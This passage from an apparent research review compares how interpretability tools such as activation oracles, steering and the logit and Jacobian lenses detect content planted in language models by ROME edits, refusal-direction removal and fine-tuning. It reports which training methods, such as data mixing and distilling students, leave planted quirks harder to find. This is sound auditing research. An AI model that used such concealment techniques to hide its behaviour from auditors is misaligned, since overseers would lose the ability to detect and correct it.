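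A ROME edit also changes activations on unrelated text, though for a different reason. The following is a derivation from the formula, not an experimental result. The original and edited models compute the same activations until they reach the edited matrix, where ROME adds $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^Tk$ to the output for key $k$. If $\bar{k}$ is the average key, the average difference is

$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T\bar{k}$$

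Unless this happens to be zero, it lies exactly along the edit's output direction $\Lambda$, whatever the texts are about.

The trace would be much smaller than the change at the edited subject. Let $\hat{C}$ be $C$ divided by the number of keys used to compute it. As a fraction of the full change, the root-mean-square change at ordinary keys is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k_*^T\hat{C}^{-1}k_*}}$$

The average of $k^T\hat{C}^{-1}k$ over ordinary keys equals the number of input dimensions, which is 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. For a subject with a typical key, the change on ordinary text would therefore be about 1/80 of the full change, and the average difference could be no larger than that.

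Even a small trace might be readable, because Patchscope and steering both rescale the vector. But nobody appears to have tested whether they would produce "Rome" from $\Lambda$. An examiner who can compute the activation difference also has both models, and could find $\Lambda$ more directly by subtracting one model's weights from the other's.

Removing a direction $r$ exactly also leaves a trace. The edited model's residual stream has no component along $r$, so the average difference contains the original model's average component along $r$ with the sign reversed. Any changes the removal causes in later layers add to this difference.

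Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace of fine-tuning. Adding just 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about a false fact made a clear difference. With equal amounts of both, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. But in Llama 3.2 1B, mixing also weakened the planted fact, which may explain some of the reduction.

ROME's covariance matrix plays a role loosely similar to that of mixing, since it limits the edit's effect on ordinary text. But a ROME edit still gives the subject's key exactly the chosen value, while mixing changes what the model learns.

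### The same behavior from different training methods

*The Model Organism Lottery* controls for how strongly each model shows the planted behavior. Its 61 models come from two small base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and each has one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a tendency to bring up submarines in military contexts.

The researchers used seven training methods. Three trained a finished chat model on synthetic documents, on example conversations, or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Three more added an equal amount of unrelated data to each of these. The seventh, "integrated" method repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original post-training with data for the quirk included. For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the training until nearly all the models showed it at rates within six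 percentage points of the integrated version.

They then applied four tools: *activation oracles*, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the *Jacobian lens*. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how later layers transform an activation. Some training methods still made quirks much easier to find than others. The integrated models had roughly the lowest or second-lowest scores with activation oracles and steering for every quirk and base model.

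The researchers also trained "student" models on the quirky models' answers, starting each one from the other base model. These students were often even harder to interpret. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk.

| Models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
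| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given DPO after chat training | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO models | 4.8% |

The researchers suggest that some quirks are easy to find because the training data is written in an unnatural style. A student model learns from its teacher's ordinary answers instead, so it may pick up the quirk without the style.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a much more consistent benefit, but they did not match their models on how strongly each had learned the planted facts. Models trained on synthetic data about submarines were generally harder to interpret than models trained on existing data, though both mentioned submarines equally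 often.

None of the 61 models contains a locate-then-edit change or a removed direction. If training methods alone can produce such different scores for one behavior, a score on ROME edits is unlikely to predict a score on fine-tuned models. But these results can't show whether edits would be easier to find than fine-tuned behaviors, because an edit has neither a training set with a recognizable style nor a series of gradual updates.

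### Preserved abilities and the logit lens

Damage to the model's other abilities may explain some of this variation. *How to train your model organism* reexamined 19 OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery* and found that the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general abilities. How much it revealed had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 0.61 with the quality of chat answers. The 19 models cover three quirks, which differ in how easy they are to find, so preserved ability may not be the cause.

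Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in a larger set of models. In *Pando*, they trained 720 models to use a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car with given features. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict others. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based tools improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but the logit lens did not reliably help.

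*How to train your model organism* retrained 80 of these models with DPO, which preserved more of their general abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most in the models whose abilities had recovered most, so the way Zhong and colleagues trained the models may partly explain its poor results in *Pando*.

The relationship varies by tool and behavior. In a new set of models with planted medical biases, the Jacobian lens revealed more of a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), but less of a gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality (−0.40). A behavior can therefore be easier or harder to find in a more realistic organism. All these results are correlations, and the paper doesn't claim that preserving abilities causes the difference.

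One of the paper's remedies applies directly to weight edits. It averages the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W_q = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In a model with an age bias, $q = 0.8$ left the bias about as strong as before, while reducing $q$ brought the other abilities closer to the original model's. For a ROME edit, averaging the original and edited weights in the same way gives $W + q\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the update. In the two-dimensional example, $q = 0.5$ would map the edited key to $(2,1)$ instead of $(3,1)$. Since ROME makes models unusually confident in the new answer, a weakened edit might be a more realistic target. It would still have rank one and the same two directions, so the weight difference would be just as easy to recognize.

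### The missing head-to-head comparison

No published study appears to have planted the same content in three ways (with ROME or MEMIT, by removing a direction, and by fine-tuning) and then applied the same interpretability tools to all the resulting models. Some studies cover part of this comparison. Yao and colleagues used the logit lens on both ROME edits and fine-tuned facts. Messenger tested both fine-tuned and abliterated models, but other people made these models with different data and methods.

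*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) compares two ways of giving a model new facts, MEMIT edits and statements in the prompt. It uses them to evaluate measures of whether a model's explanations reflect its reasoning, not tools for finding the facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) examines whether the localization patterns found for factual edits apply to other kinds of learning. It varies what the model learns, so it can't isolate the effect of the planting method.

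A full comparison would need two kinds of content, because ROME can't plant a general loss of refusal and removing one direction can't plant a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. For a single fact, researchers could compare ROME, MEMIT, SDF and fine-tuning on short statements. For reduced refusal, they could compare removing a direction with fine-tuning. Both experiments would include models fine-tuned from the same base model as a common reference.

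The researchers would also have to match how strongly each model shows the planted content, because two models might both give the new answer while one assigns it a probability of 99 percent and the other 40 percent. They could weaken the ROME edits or train the other models longer until the probabilities were similar on the original prompt and paraphrases. They would also need to compare general abilities and answers about neighboring subjects, since a damaged model might be easier to identify because of the damage alone.

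Each tool should have the same access to every model. Only someone with the original weights can compute the rank of the weight difference, which would immediately distinguish a ROME edit from most fine-tuning. A separate comparison without the original weights would show whether a tool can find the content in the model itself. As in *Pando*, an agent that could only ask the models questions would provide a baseline for what the tools add. The experiment would have to include several facts and base models, because the order of training methods changed often in *The Model Organism Lottery*.

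The researchers could also test localization by fine-tuning only the matrix that ROME edits, much as the INJ benchmark confines training to chosen neurons. The ROME edit and the fine-tuned change would then have the same known location and content. If a method found one and missed the other, the cause would have to be a difference in the size, direction or side effects of the two changes.
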